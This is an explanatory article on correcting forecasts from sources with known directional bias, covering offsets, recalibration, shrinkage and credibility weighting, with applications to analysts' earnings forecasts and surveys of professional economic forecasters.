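# Statistical correction of forecasts from sources with known directional bias

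## The arithmetic of correcting a biased forecast

Statistical correction of a forecast means using a source's past errors to adjust its next prediction. It suits sources that keep missing in the same direction, such as a stock analyst whose earnings estimates are too high year after year, or a pollster whose polls overstate support for the party that pays for them. Meteorologists and economists have corrected forecasts this way for more than fifty years. The method requires a record of resolved forecasts, meaning ones whose outcomes are known. Weather services have thousands of these, but many of the sources that people would most like to correct, including the heads of AI companies, have only a handful. Much of the arithmetic therefore concerns how little can be inferred from so few forecasts.

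### Bias and noise

Suppose a source has made five forecasts with errors of +12, −2, +1, −2 and +6, where an error is the forecast minus the outcome. The average error is +3, meaning the forecasts were too high on average, so the obvious correction is to subtract 3 from the source's next forecast. Applied to the original five, this correction would have moved three further from the truth but shrunk the two largest errors. The mean squared error, which is the average of the squared errors and so gives large errors more weight, would have fallen from 37.8 to 28.8.

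Those errors combine directional bias and noise. Directional bias, b, is the average error that the source would show over a very long run of forecasts. Noise is the scatter of the individual errors around that average, and its variance is s². Siegert and Stephenson (2019), in *Forecast Recalibration and Multimodel Combination*, distinguish the two by predictability. If a temperature forecast consistently runs 2 degrees warm, it is rational to lower the next one by 2 degrees, but the random part of the error gives no basis for such a correction.

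Write each error as b plus a random part that averages zero. Square it and take the average, and the cross term drops out:

mean squared error = b² + s²

Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969), in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, split the error of business forecasts in this way. For a source with b = 3 and s = 6, the total is 9 + 36 = 45. Even with exact knowledge of the bias, a fixed correction could only reduce the total to 36, which lowers the typical miss (the square root of the total) from 6.7 to 6.0, a modest gain.

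The sign convention for bias varies across the literature. Economists often subtract the forecast from the outcome, as Mincer and Zarnowitz did and as *Are the Bank of Korea's Inflation Forecasts Biased Toward the Target?* (2025) does, so a positive bias in their tables means the forecasts were too low.

### Offset, regression, recalibration

The simplest correction is to subtract a fixed amount, called an offset, from every forecast. If a source forecasts 50 and its past forecasts were 3 too high on average, the corrected forecast is 47. This method assumes that the source overshoots by the same amount for large and small predictions.

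Often it does not. A source may exaggerate, so that its high forecasts are too high and its low ones too low. Mincer and Zarnowitz therefore fitted a straight line to past pairs of forecasts and outcomes:

outcome = α + β × forecast

The corrected value of a new forecast is the value of the fitted line at that forecast. If α = 0 and β = 1, the forecast needs no correction. A slope β below 1 means the forecasts are exaggerated. On a chart of outcomes against forecasts, the correction first shifts the fitted line until its middle lies on the diagonal where forecast equals outcome, which corrects the offset. It then rotates the line onto the diagonal, which corrects the scale.

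Bias and a wrong slope are separate faults. Take a source with α = 1 and β = 0.5 whose forecasts average 2. Its outcomes also average 2, so it has no bias, but its forecast of 4 should be 3 and its forecast of 0 should be 1. Mincer and Zarnowitz scored eleven annual forecasts of US gross national product, for 1953 to 1963, from each of several groups of business economists. In one group, bias accounted for 39 percent of the mean squared error and a wrong slope for 5 percent, while in another, bias accounted for 5 percent and the slope for 55 percent. An offset would have improved the first group's forecasts considerably and the second's very little.

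Siegert and Stephenson fitted such a line to a climate model's forecasts of sea temperature in the part of the Pacific where El Niño develops. The slope was 1.57, which means the model's forecasts varied too little. The fitted line lowers a forecast of 27.0°C to 26.69°C and raises one of 30.0°C to 31.32°C, whereas a single offset would move both in the same direction.

Probabilities need a different treatment because the outcome of a yes-or-no event is either 0 or 1, so no single forecast of 70 percent is ever exactly right. The mean squared error still works as a score, and is called the Brier score. To correct the forecasts, an analyst can collect all the occasions on which the source said roughly 80 percent and count how often the event happened. If it happened 60 percent of the time, the analyst treats the next forecast of 80 percent as 60 percent. Repeating this at every level produces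 a calibration curve, which plots the rate at which events happened against the probability the source gave. Replacing the stated probability with the rate on the curve is called recalibration. Satopää, Jensen and colleagues (2015) state the general rule in *Partial Information Framework*, which is to replace each forecast x with the expected outcome when the source says x.

A curve drawn level by level uses up data fast, since every level needs its own stock of resolved forecasts. Where those are few, Siegert and Stephenson recommend assuming a simple shape with a small number of coefficients. For probabilities the usual choice is a logistic fit, which is a straight line through the logarithms of the odds. In terms of the odds themselves it reads

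corrected odds = c × (stated odds)^β

A forecast of 80 percent has odds of 4 to 1. With β = 1 and c = ½, the corrected odds are 2 to 1, or 67 percent, and a forecast of 50 percent becomes 33. This correction is the counterpart of an offset and suits a source that overestimates every probability. With c = 1 and β = ½, 80 percent again becomes 67, but 20 percent rises to 33, which suits a source whose forecasts are too extreme in both directions.

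### When an offset pays

So far the bias has been a known quantity. In practice the user estimates it from n past errors, and the estimate carries noise of its own. The average of n independent errors has variance s²/n around the true bias. Subtract that average from a new forecast and the bias cancels, but two random parts remain, the noise in the new forecast and the noise in the estimate:

mean squared error after correction = s² + s²/n

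Before correction it was b² + s². The offset therefore helps only if

b² > s²/n, or equivalently n > s²/b²

With b = 3 and s = 6, the break-even point is 36/9 = 4 past errors. Correcting the forecast using three past errors gives an expected squared error of 36 + 12 = 48, worse than the 45 from leaving it alone. Using five gives 36 + 7.2 = 43.2, which is slightly better. The bias is real in both cases, but three errors are too few to estimate it well enough to justify a full correction.

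The same trade-off between bias and variance arises wherever statisticians remove a bias. *When correcting for regression to the mean is worse than no correction* (2025) found that, when estimating the slope of a relationship from a small sample, a crude and biased method could be more accurate than the corrected ones, because its bias caused less error than the variance they added.

For yes-or-no events, a correction can need many resolved forecasts before it improves accuracy. An event that happens at rate q has a noise variance of q(1 − q). If a source says 80 percent and the true rate is 60 percent, then b = 0.2 and s² = 0.24, and the correction starts to help on average after 0.24/0.04, or six, resolved forecasts at that level. If the source says 2 percent and the true rate is 1 percent, it overstates the risk by a factor of two, but the break-even point is 0.0099/0.0001, or 99 resolved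 forecasts. The event would have happened in about one of those 99 cases.

A fitted line adds more estimation error than an offset because it has two numbers to estimate. *Parameter uncertainty in forecast recalibration* (Siegert, Sansom and Williams, 2015) gives the full expression, in which the variance of the corrected forecast grows by a factor of 1 + 1/n plus a term that rises with the distance of the new forecast from the average of the old ones. For a forecast at a typical distance, that term is about 1/n. Refitting the scale therefore reduces the error only when the wrong slope adds more than roughly s²/n to the mean squared error. In work on seasonal and longer climate forecasts, Sansom, Ferro and colleagues likewise concluded that simple recalibration may outperform complex methods when training data are limited.

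The break-even condition suggests that correction can be worthwhile even when the measured bias is not statistically significant. The condition is met when the bias exceeds s/√n, which is one standard error of the estimate, while the conventional test requires about two. Doubling the threshold quadruples the number of past errors needed, so the source with b = 3 and s = 6 would need around sixteen to pass the test, but only five to meet the break-even condition. *Debiasing forecasts* (2003) examined the test under conditions that met its assumptions and still concluded that always correcting is preferable in most practical settings. *Improving the accuracy of forward exchange rate forecasts* (2007) reports significant gains in accuracy for pound–dollar forecasts even where the measured bias was not significant. Both results are consistent with the break-even condition, provided the bias remains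 stable.

### Keeping part of the offset

Nothing obliges the user to choose between the whole offset and none of it. Suppose he subtracts a fraction w of the average past error. A part (1 − w) of the bias stays in, and only w of the estimation noise comes in:

mean squared error = (1 − w)²b² + s² + w²s²/n

Differentiate with respect to w, set the result to zero, and the best fraction is

w = b² / (b² + s²/n) = n / (n + s²/b²)

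Jewson and Hawkins (2009), in *Improving the expected accuracy of forecasts of future climate*, derived the same expression for a different purpose, to damp an uncertain projection of climate change towards no change. This partial correction is called shrinkage. For the running example, the expression gives the following.

| Past errors | Uncorrected | Full offset | Best fraction | Error with best fraction |
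|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 72.0 | 0.20 | 43.2 |
| 3 | 45 | 48.0 | 0.43 | 41.1 |
| 4 | 45 | 45.0 | 0.50 | 40.5 |
| 5 | 45 | 43.2 | 0.56 | 40.0 |
| 10 | 45 | 39.6 | 0.71 | 38.6 |
| 20 | 45 | 37.8 | 0.83 | 37.5 |

With three past errors, the full offset makes forecasts worse, but the shrunken offset improves them by more than the full offset does with five. By twenty errors, the choice between them hardly matters.

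The best fraction depends on b, which the user does not know. Jewson and Hawkins warn that substituting the measured average for b weakens the result. The square of the measured average exceeds b² by s²/n on average, so the formula keeps too much of the offset. For example, if a source has no bias, s = 6 and there are three past errors, the square of the measured average will typically be about 12, the same as s²/n, and the formula will keep half of an offset that should be zero.

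Actuaries solved this problem by looking at other sources. An insurer wants to set a premium for a driver with three years of claims, and knows how much drivers differ from one another. The open textbook chapter *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory* gives the weight on the driver's own record as n/(n + K), where K is the variance within one driver's record divided by the variance of the true averages across drivers. Translated to forecasts, keep

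n / (n + k), with k = noise variance ÷ variance of bias across sources

If the biases of similar sources scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 3, and the noise variance is 36, then k, the ratio of noise variance to bias variance, is 36/9 = 4. If a source's three past errors average +5, its estimated bias is 3/(3 + 4) of that, or about 2.1, which the user subtracts from its next forecast. Rating systems for pollsters use constants of this form.

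The weight not given to the source's own record can go to the average bias of similar sources. If that average is +2, it gets the remaining 4/7 of the weight, and the offset becomes 3/7 × 5 + 4/7 × 2 = 3.3. A source with no record gets the full +2, which is a class offset. The correction then depends on which sources count as similar. Estimating k requires resolved forecasts from a fair number of sources, and where those are lacking, actuaries sometimes set k by judgement.

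A cruder rule is to apply half the offset, however long the record is. With w = ½ the break-even condition loosens to b² > s²/(3n), a third of the earlier threshold, and correcting the source with b = 3 and s = 6 helps once there are two past errors. The rule is more robust when the record is short, but when the record is long it leaves half of a well-measured bias in the forecast.

### What the formulas take for granted

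The full offset works best when the bias is constant. If the bias was 3 while the record was building up and has since fallen to 1.5, the full offset leaves the forecast 1.5 too low instead of 1.5 too high, and adds estimation noise. Once a bias has halved, therefore, the full offset doesn't improve the forecast, however many past errors are used to estimate it. *Adjusting judgemental extrapolations using Theil's method and discounted weighted regression* (1997) warns that fitted lines can also correct for biases that no longer apply, and suggests giving recent errors more weight. That helps the correction follow a changing bias, but it also shortens the effective record, which raises s²/n.

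In *Improving Biased Forecasts in Real Time*, Croushore (2026) took the average one-year inflation forecast from a long-running survey of US professional forecasters and corrected it at each date using only the errors known by then. The average error from 1971 to 2022 was close to zero, but only because periods of bias in opposite directions cancelled out. A full correction based on the previous five years of errors made the typical error 12 percent larger, and one based on the previous ten years made it 22 percent larger. Half the correction made the typical error 1 percent smaller with five years of errors and 7 percent larger with ten. None of these differences was statistically significant. With ten-year windows, correcting only when a test designed for shifting bias gave a signal removed the loss of accuracy. The advice always to correct seems to apply to biases that last.

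Errors must also be roughly independent of one another. If five forecasts all missed the same recession, the same surprise affects all five errors. When every pair of past errors has a correlation of 0.5, five errors carry as much information about the bias as 1.7 independent ones, and no number of errors can carry as much as more than 2. The source with b = 3 and s = 6 needs more than 4 independent errors, so at that correlation it could never have enough. Year-ahead inflation forecasts issued every quarter have this problem because neighbouring forecasts cover mostly the same months.

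Calculating a forecast's error also requires an agreed outcome. Statistical agencies revise their figures for years, and both the measured bias and the effect of correcting it can depend heavily on which version is used. In an earlier version of *Improving Biased Forecasts in Real Time*, Croushore (2025) found that forecasts of corporate profits as a share of US output were too low by 0.05 percentage points when compared with an early official figure, and by 1.2 points when compared with the latest one. Adjusting the forecasts by the full bias estimated from ten years of errors made the typical error 33 percent larger against the early figures and 7 percent smaller against the latest. When a forecast is verbal rather than numerical, the parties may not even agree that it has resolved.

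The formulas also assume that the source won't change its forecasts in response to being corrected, but an analyst who expects investors to discount "buy" ratings can issue more of them.

Finally, past forecasts must not be selected for the record because they failed. Famous blunders are easier to find than forecasts that came true. Suppose a source has no bias and bell-shaped noise with s = 6, and a critic collects only the forecasts that turned out too high. Their errors will average +4.8. Subtracting 4.8 from the source's next forecast raises the expected squared error from 36 to about 59, and collecting more blunders does not reduce it.

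## Analysts' forecasts of company earnings

Analysts at brokerage firms forecast the earnings per share of the companies they follow, and commercial databases store each forecast next to the figure that the company later announced. The databases include accurate forecasts as well as inaccurate ones, so researchers don't have to rely on the errors people remember. Researchers usually correct the consensus, which is the mean or median of the analysts' forecasts for one company. Thousands of companies report every year, which gives enough outcomes to estimate an offset that varies with the company and the date. But each company has only four quarterly outcomes a year, so most of the corrections below also use data from other companies.

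Most of these studies use the opposite sign for errors, and the figures below reverse it where necessary.

### A bias that shrinks as the announcement nears

Analysts' forecasts of a company's annual earnings tend to start too high and fall as the announcement approaches. In *Do Analysts Trade off Bias and Uncertainty?*, Aiolfi, Rodriguez and Timmermann (2008) found that forecasts for companies in the Dow Jones index were biased upward twelve months ahead, but that the bias had disappeared or turned slightly negative by the last months before the announcement. The standard deviation of the errors also fell, from 12 cents a share at twelve months to less than 3 cents at one month.

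A single offset therefore does not work for all horizons. Suppose the consensus is 6 cents too high a year ahead and 1 cent too low in the final month. The average bias is 2.5 cents. Subtracting it leaves the early forecast 3.5 cents too high and makes the late one 3.5 cents too low instead of 1.

A sliding offset would do better, and Aiolfi and colleagues give a reason for its shape. In their model, an analyst loses more by forecasting too low than by forecasting too high, and the cost of a miss rises steeply with its size. The best forecast for such an analyst lies above the expected outcome by

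bias = ½ψσ²

where σ² is the variance of earnings given what the analyst knows, and ψ measures how lopsided the costs are. Doubling the standard deviation quadruples the bias. If earnings follow a random walk, the variance grows in proportion to the time remaining, and so does the bias: 6 cents at twelve months implies 3 cents at six and half a cent at one. The model cannot produce the slight negative bias near the announcement unless the costs change sign, which might happen if analysts prefer, late in the year, to set a figure that the company can beat. A user with enough data is probably better off estimating a separate offset for each horizon than trusting the formula in the last month.

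The bias also changes over time. *Experts' earning forecasts* (2004) found that it was very strong in the early 1990s, nearly disappeared in 1993–95 and grew again during the internet bubble. By 2003 it was small again for forecasts three months ahead, though still significant at six months. An offset estimated from the 1993–95 errors would have been close to zero just as the bias was returning. The bias was also smaller for larger companies, which is another reason not to apply one offset to every forecast.

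### A few large misses

The last forecasts before an announcement can appear biased or unbiased, depending on the statistic used. Abarbanell and Lehavy (2003), in *Biased forecasts or biased earnings?*, examined 33,548 quarterly consensus forecasts from 1985 to 1998 and expressed each error as a percentage of the share price. On average, the consensus was too high by 0.126 percent, or about 6 cents for a $50 share. But the median error was zero, and more forecasts were too low (48 percent) than too high (40 percent). The remaining 12 percent were exactly right.

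A small number of very large misses explains the difference. Errors of more than 1 percent of the share price made up 9 percent of the sample, and among these the forecast was too high two and a half times as often as it was too low. Among errors of up to 0.1 percent, forecasts that were too low outnumbered those that were too high by about eight to five. Removing roughly the worst 3 percent of overestimates brought the mean error close to zero.

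This makes the mean a poor guide to the typical forecast. Lowering every forecast by 0.126 would have moved at least 60 percent of them further from the outcome: all those that were already too low or exactly right. It would still have reduced the mean squared error, but by less than 3 percent. The averages that Abarbanell and Lehavy report for each tenth of the errors imply a mean squared error of at least 0.55, of which the bias accounts for 0.126², or 0.016. By the break-even condition, a company with this bias and scatter would need more than 33 independent past errors, or over eight years of quarterly reports, before an offset based on its own record would reduce its expected squared error.

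Whether to subtract the mean or the median error depends on how much large errors matter to the user. Subtracting the mean error minimises the average squared error, which suits a user for whom one very large error outweighs many small ones. Subtracting the median error minimises the average absolute error, and here it means leaving the forecast unchanged. Researchers who drop the largest errors as outliers before taking a mean get a result closer to the median, sometimes without intending to. Abarbanell and Lehavy object to dropping them without a reason, because extreme errors may reflect analysts' incentives or habits of thought as much as small errors do.

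Some of the measured bias may come from the companies. The largest overestimates coincided with unusually large negative accruals, the accounting adjustments that separate reported earnings from cash. The surplus of small underestimates disappeared when Abarbanell and Lehavy removed unexpected accruals from reported earnings. Companies can write off more than they need to in a bad quarter, or raise reported earnings slightly when they would otherwise fall just short of the consensus. Barth, Landsman and colleagues (2024), in *Are Analyst Forecast Errors Really Kinky?*, instead attribute part of the pattern of small positive surprises to strategic behaviour by analysts. For predicting the announced figure, the cause matters mainly because a change in accounting practice could shift the bias even if analysts' behaviour stayed the same.

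### Carrying the last error forward

The large misses are partly predictable, because they tend to follow earlier ones. Abarbanell and Lehavy sorted analysts' forecasts by the forecast error for the same company in the previous quarter.

| | All quarters | After a forecast that was too high | After a forecast that was too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error (% of share price) | +0.126 | +0.305 | −0.017 |
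| Median error | 0 | +0.043 | −0.042 |
| Share too high | 40% | 54% | 30% |
| Share too low | 48% | 36% | 59% |

Fedyk (2017), in *Refining financial analysts' forecasts by predicting earnings forecast errors*, turned this serial correlation into a correction. She modelled the quarterly errors of the consensus as a process in which each error depends on the one before:

predicted error = c + φ × last error

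The user estimates c and φ from past quarters, computes the predicted error and subtracts it from the new consensus. If c = 0, φ = 0.2 and last quarter's consensus was 10 cents too high, the user lowers this quarter's consensus by 2 cents. This model fitted the errors best of those Fedyk tried. The correlation did not vary systematically with the industry, the analyst's experience or the brokerage, which supports estimating one coefficient for all companies from their pooled data.

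The possible gain in accuracy is small. If successive errors have a correlation of r, a linear correction removes a share r² of their variance. Abarbanell and Lehavy measured a correlation of 0.15, which implies a reduction of about 2 percent in the variance and 1 percent in the typical error. The correlation was strongest among the worst overestimates and close to zero in most of the rest of the sample. A regression on the last error gave a slope of 0.23 after forecasts that were too high, but only 0.05, statistically indistinguishable from zero, after forecasts that were too low. A user who cares about squared error should therefore lower the consensus after earnings fall short of the forecast, and probably leave it alone after they exceed it.

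### Comparing analysts with the accounts

A richer correction uses data from the company's accounts. The older method regresses analysts' past errors on characteristics such as sales growth and accruals, then applies the coefficients to this year's figures to predict this year's errors. The accounting researcher Eric So (2012), in *A New Approach to Predicting Analyst Forecast Errors*, argues that these coefficients are biased because analysts' forecasts also reflect private information and pressure from employers, which the regression omits. If the pressure is greatest on analysts who cover fast-growing companies, for example, the coefficient on growth will partly reflect that pressure. The resulting bias can go in either direction and can vary between companies and years.

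This objection matters less when the goal is only to predict the error. If pressure always accompanies growth, growth predicts the error whatever the cause, and problems arise only when one occurs without the other. The older method has a clearer weakness when its inputs come only from company accounts. It then predicts the same error for two companies with identical accounts, even if analysts forecast earnings of $2 a share for one and $3 for the other.

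The alternative that So proposes uses that difference, because it forecasts the earnings instead of the errors. The procedure has three steps.

1. Regress the latest annual earnings of all companies on nine characteristics from the year before, including earnings, accruals, asset growth, dividends and share price.
2. Apply the coefficients to each company's current characteristics, which gives a "characteristic forecast" of next year's earnings.
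3. Subtract the characteristic forecast from the analysts' consensus. The gap is the predicted error.

He tested this on 51,591 company-years from 1980 to 2009, leaving out financial companies and shares priced below $5. For companies whose financial year ends in December, he compared the forecasts at the end of May, when the previous year's accounts were public. Analysts' forecasts were on average 22 cents a share too high. The characteristic forecasts were on average 11 cents too low, which was not statistically significantly different from zero.

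The characteristic forecasts correlated less closely with actual earnings than the analysts' forecasts did (0.73 against 0.78). When So regressed actual earnings on both, each added information, and the analysts' forecast received the larger weight. Subtracting the whole gap between the two from the analysts' forecast would leave only the characteristic forecast, so it is normally better to subtract only part of it.

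The paper's theoretical rule for adjusting analysts' forecasts is to remove the average error from both the analysts' forecast and the characteristic forecast, then weight the two by their precision, which is one divided by the noise variance. If analysts forecast $2.50 and the characteristic forecast is $2.00, removing the average errors gives $2.28 and $2.11. If the characteristic forecast has twice the noise variance, it gets a third of the weight, and the corrected forecast is about $2.22. The rule assumes that the two sets of errors are independent, which seems doubtful for forecasts built on the same accounts.

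When both used the same nine characteristics, the gap predicted analysts' errors considerably better than the older method, with a t-statistic about three times as large. It also predicted how analysts would revise their forecasts before the announcement, and the older method added nothing once the gap was in the regression. Even a crude version that used last year's earnings as the benchmark had some predictive power.

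Next, So tested whether the correction could predict share returns as well as forecast errors. If investors already correct the consensus themselves, share prices will reflect the correction, and trading on it will earn nothing even if it predicts errors well. An earlier study by Hughes, Liu and Su had found this pattern and concluded that investors already allowed for the bias. So tested a strategy of buying, each year, the fifth of companies whose characteristic forecasts were highest relative to the consensus and selling short the fifth where they were lowest. Before trading costs, the strategy returned an average of 5.8 percent in the first year and made money in 22 of the 30 years. The result held after So controlled for the known tendency of prices to keep drifting in the direction of the last earnings surprise.

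Returns averaged about 1 percent a year when investor sentiment was low and more than 10 percent when it was high. Analysts' errors were also largest in the high-sentiment years, so a correction with fixed coefficients would have adjusted their forecasts too little in those years.

### A machine-learning benchmark

Linear regression assumes that each characteristic has the same effect at every level and for every company. Van Binsbergen, Han and Lopez-Lira (2020), in *Man vs. Machine Learning*, replaced it with a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree repeatedly splits past cases into smaller groups. It might first separate companies by whether the analysts' forecast is above some threshold, then divide each group by the ratio of share price to book value. Its prediction for a new company is the average earnings of the past cases in the same group.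 Each tree uses a random sample of the cases and a random selection of the variables, so the trees make different mistakes and averaging cancels some of them.

The inputs were 67 financial ratios, recent earnings, growth rates, share prices, four kinds of macroeconomic data and the analysts' own forecast. Including the analysts' forecast lets the model use any private information they have while adjusting for their bias. Every month the researchers trained the model on the most recent year of data, or two years for the longest horizon, and produced forecasts from one quarter to two years ahead. The analysts' forecast minus the model's estimates the conditional bias, which is the error to expect in the analysts' forecast for a particular company and date, given what is known about the company. Because the analysts' forecast is already an input to the model, the user can correct that forecast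 by subtracting the whole difference.

The model's forecasts had a lower mean squared error than the analysts' forecasts. According to the 2020 paper, So's linear forecasts had not beaten the analysts on this measure. In the abstract of the published version, van Binsbergen and colleagues wrote more broadly that commonly used linear models do not work outside the data used to fit them. The estimated bias was upward on average and larger at longer horizons. Shares with the most over-optimistic forecasts later earned lower returns. A strategy that traded against the predicted errors earned 1.54 percent a month beyond what standard risk factors explain, or about 20 percent a year.

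Zhang, Zhu and Linnainmaa (2025), in *Man versus Machine Learning Revisited*, re-examined that result and traced its advantage over earlier studies to look-ahead bias, the use of information that nobody had at the time of the forecast. When they removed this bias, the excess return disappeared, and neither other machine-learning models nor combinations of them restored it. Linear models were just as accurate and produced more profitable trades. Van Binsbergen and colleagues had also found that companies with the most inflated forecasts were more likely to issue new shares, as one would expect if managers knew the forecasts were too high. That finding relied on the same benchmark, so look-ahead bias may affect it as well.

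Leaks of this kind are easy to introduce when forecasts take a long time to resolve. The error in a forecast made in March for the year ending in December is unknown until the following year, so a model fitted in June must leave that forecast out, even though a database downloaded ten years later shows both the forecast and its outcome. Ye compared analysts with machine-learning models across 47 markets and gave the models only the information available on the date of each analyst's forecast.

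Even without a leak, the benchmark has errors. *Behavioral Machine Learning?* (2023) found that machine-learning forecasts of earnings were nearly unbiased one year ahead but overreacted strongly to news at two years. The paper attributes the overreaction to noise in the input data, which matters more at longer horizons, combined with the shrinkage that such models apply to their estimates. Part of the gap between analyst and machine forecasts at two years may therefore be the machine's error, and subtracting the whole gap would add that error to the corrected forecast.

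### Steady errors are worth more than small ones

Analysts' forecasts differ in noise as well as bias, and once users correct for the bias, only the noise causes errors. Hilary and Hsu (2013), in *Analyst Forecast Consistency*, illustrate this with two analysts. One always forecasts earnings 3 cents too low. The other forecasts 2 cents too high half the time and 2 cents too low the other half. The second analyst is more accurate and has no bias, but the first is more useful because adding 3 cents makes that analyst's forecasts exactly right.

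After correction, a biased analyst can be more accurate than an unbiased one even if the biased analyst's errors vary somewhat. If analyst A's errors average −3 cents with a standard deviation of 1 cent, and analyst B's average zero with a standard deviation of 2 cents, A's uncorrected mean squared error is 9 + 1 = 10 and B's is 4. Correcting A's forecasts with an offset estimated from eight past quarters reduces A's mean squared error to 1 + 1/8, or about 1.1. With an offset estimated from only one past quarter, it would be 1 + 1 = 2, which is still lower than B's.

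The weights for combining the two forecasts depend on whether A is corrected first. If the forecasts' errors are independent, weighting each analyst by the inverse of the uncorrected mean squared error gives A 29 percent of the weight. Correcting A first gives it 78 percent. Weights based on raw accuracy would therefore favour B, even though A's forecast is more accurate after correction.

Hilary and Hsu tested whether investors act as if they understand this, using quarterly forecasts from 1994 to 2006 by analysts with at least eight quarters of experience. They measured how much a company's share price moved in the three days around a forecast revision, and ranked the analysts covering each company by consistency, meaning how little their errors varied. Prices responded more to consistent analysts, and the effect of consistency was two to four times that of accuracy. Consistent analysts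 were also less likely to move to a less prestigious brokerage. Some analysts seem to have deliberately issued low forecasts that managers could beat, hoping to get better access to information in return.

The main test rated each analyst over the whole period, which gave the researchers hindsight that investors did not have. *Management Forecast Consistency* (Hilary, Hsu and Wang, 2014), a later study of forecasts by company managers, avoided this by using only the previous two years. It covered 6,813 quarterly forecasts issued between 2002 and 2010 and again found that consistency moved prices more than accuracy did.

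In their example, the correction turns apparently bad news into good news. Investors expect earnings of 50 cents a share, and a manager whose forecasts are always 3 cents too low predicts 48. The forecast looks disappointing, but the corrected figure is 51 cents, so investors who know the manager's record should raise their estimate. Institutional investors and experienced analysts responded more to consistent managers, whereas retail investors and inexperienced analysts gave more weight to accuracy.

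## Surveys of economic forecasters whose members change

In surveys of economists, members' records are usually short and full of gaps. The US Survey of Professional Forecasters, now run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, has collected quarterly forecasts of inflation, output and other variables since 1968. Its members work at banks, universities and forecasting firms, and they join, skip rounds and leave. Between 1968 and 2011, the number of forecasts per quarter ranged from nine to 82 and averaged 38 (Hoornweg and Franses, 2013, *Some Tools for Robustifying Econometric Analyses*).

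*Forecast Combination With Entry and Exit of Experts* (Capistrán and Timmermann, 2008), a working paper with a 2009 journal version, is the standard treatment of the problem. Capistrán and Timmermann estimated that frequent members, who reply at least 75 percent of the time, have an 84 percent chance of replying again next quarter and a 41 percent chance of returning after a quarter they skipped. Infrequent members have a 3 percent chance of returning. At these rates, a frequent member who has just replied for the first time has about one chance in five of reaching ten replies in a row, and one in 27 of reaching twenty.

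The group of forecasters who reply to the European Central Bank's survey also changes from round to round. *On the Aggregation of Probability Assessments* (2020) counted 103 members between 1999 and 2019, none of whom replied in every round. Only 18 remained after the researchers excluded anyone who had missed more than four rounds in a row.

### Why member-by-member regression breaks down

If every member had replied every quarter, the natural method would be to regress outcomes on all the members' forecasts at once. The coefficients would adjust for each member's scale, and members whose forecasts duplicate each other's would share their weight. Computing the coefficients requires the variance of each member's forecasts and the covariance of each pair, which is 741 numbers for 38 members, and each year adds four outcomes. Some pairs of members never replied in the same quarter, so there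 are no data from which to estimate their covariance.

The user can limit the regression to members who share an unbroken run of forecasts, but this discards everyone else's forecasts. Capistrán and Timmermann tried this on simulated forecasts with the same pattern of participation as the real survey, requiring runs of at least 20 forecasts. In about a third of the periods, they found no suitable group and used the plain average instead.

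Correcting each member's forecasts with a separate offset does not require covariances. But by the break-even condition, if a member's bias is a quarter of the standard deviation of the noise, the correction helps on average only when the offset is estimated from more than 16 independent past errors, and a new member has no past errors to estimate it from.

### Averaging first, correcting second

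Capistrán and Timmermann's remedy is to average whoever replied, then regress past outcomes on that average. The new forecast is

corrected forecast = α + β × average

Mincer and Zarnowitz's regression of outcomes on forecasts can be applied to a survey's average forecast. The average is available for every quarter, so it has a long record even though no individual member does, and it includes forecasters who replied only once.

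The intercept removes the average bias, however unevenly the members share it. The slope deals with noise. Suppose every forecast equals a common signal plus the member's own independent noise, and the noise variance is v times the signal variance. Averaging N forecasts cancels only part of the noise, and what remains makes the average vary too much. The best slope is then

β = N / (N + v)

With v = 4 and 20 members, β is 0.83. No other linear combination does better if the members differ only in their biases, but unequal weights would in principle do better if some members are much more precise than others.

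Fitting two coefficients can still make the forecast worse when the plain average needs no correction. Capistrán and Timmermann therefore also use the Schwarz criterion, a score that rewards fit and penalises extra coefficients, to choose between the plain and the corrected average.

They compared this with several alternatives. Weights by past error, an idea that goes back to Bates and Granger (1969), are inversely proportional to each member's past mean squared error. Members with too short a record get equal weights. Shrunken weights are a compromise between regression weights and equal weights, in which the regression weights count for a share

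1 − κN / (T − N − 2)

where T is the number of past quarters and κ sets the strength of the shrinkage. With κ = 1 and 20 members, the share is 74 percent after 100 quarters and 29 percent after 50. Finally, the EM algorithm fills the gaps by alternating between estimating how a member's forecasts usually move and using those estimates to reconstruct the missing ones, after which an ordinary regression is possible.

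In simulations, gaps in forecasters' records nearly eliminated the benefit of regression weights but did not reduce that of the corrected average. An earlier version of the paper, Capistrán and Timmermann (2007), simulated 20 forecasters, some of them biased, over 100 periods. With complete records, regression weights cut the mean squared error by 13 percent relative to the plain average, and the corrected average cut it by 29 percent. With realistic gaps, the reductions were 1 percent and 41 percent. Most of the corrected average's gain probably came from the slope and had little to do with directional bias, because in the 2008 version, with complete records, it gained 26 percent even when every forecaster was unbiased. Where equal weights were already the best choice, the correction raised the mean squared error by up to 5 percent.

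### Results on the US survey

The 2008 paper covers 14 variables, one to four quarters ahead, with 74 to 77 test forecasts depending on the horizon. With the Schwarz criterion as a safeguard, the corrected average beat the plain one for close to half of the variables, including consumer prices, the GDP price index, industrial production, Treasury bill rates and unemployment. For the others it brought no gain. It tended to do well where the plain average had a significant bias or a wrong slope. Weighting forecasts by past error also beat the plain average in some cases. Regression weights did worse than the plain average in every case, even with shrinkage or the EM algorithm.

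The 2007 version gives figures for inflation. The table below restates them as the root mean squared error divided by that of the plain average, so values below 1 are improvements.

| Method | 1 quarter ahead, early data | 4 quarters ahead, early data | 1 quarter ahead, revised data | 4 quarters ahead, revised data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected average, all past quarters | 1.00 | 0.85 | 1.02 | 0.87 |
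| Corrected average, last 30 quarters | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Most accurate member so far | 0.97 | 0.95 | 1.07 | 0.91 |
| Regression weights | 3.23 | 1.05 | 3.26 | 0.95 |
| Shrunken weights, κ = 0.25 | 3.23 | 0.90 | 1.59 | 1.61 |
| Shrunken weights, κ = 1 | 7.77 | 1.31 | 3.54 | 4.78 |

The correction was worth using for forecasts a year ahead, where the 30-quarter version produced a statistically significant gain. It was not worth using for forecasts one quarter ahead, where, on the revised data, the version fitted to all past quarters did slightly worse than no correction.

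Oddly, stronger shrinkage towards equal weights made the forecasts worse. The shrinkage formula may be the cause. Hoornweg and Franses note that the share it gives to regression weights can exceed one when there are many members relative to past quarters. With nine members, ten quarters and κ = 1, the share is 10, which pushes the weights far from equality.

### The forecast combination puzzle

A simple average of forecasts often beats a weighted average designed to be optimal, a finding economists call the forecast combination puzzle. Much of the explanation is that the weights have to be estimated, and errors in those estimates increase forecast error by more than the ideal weights would reduce it.

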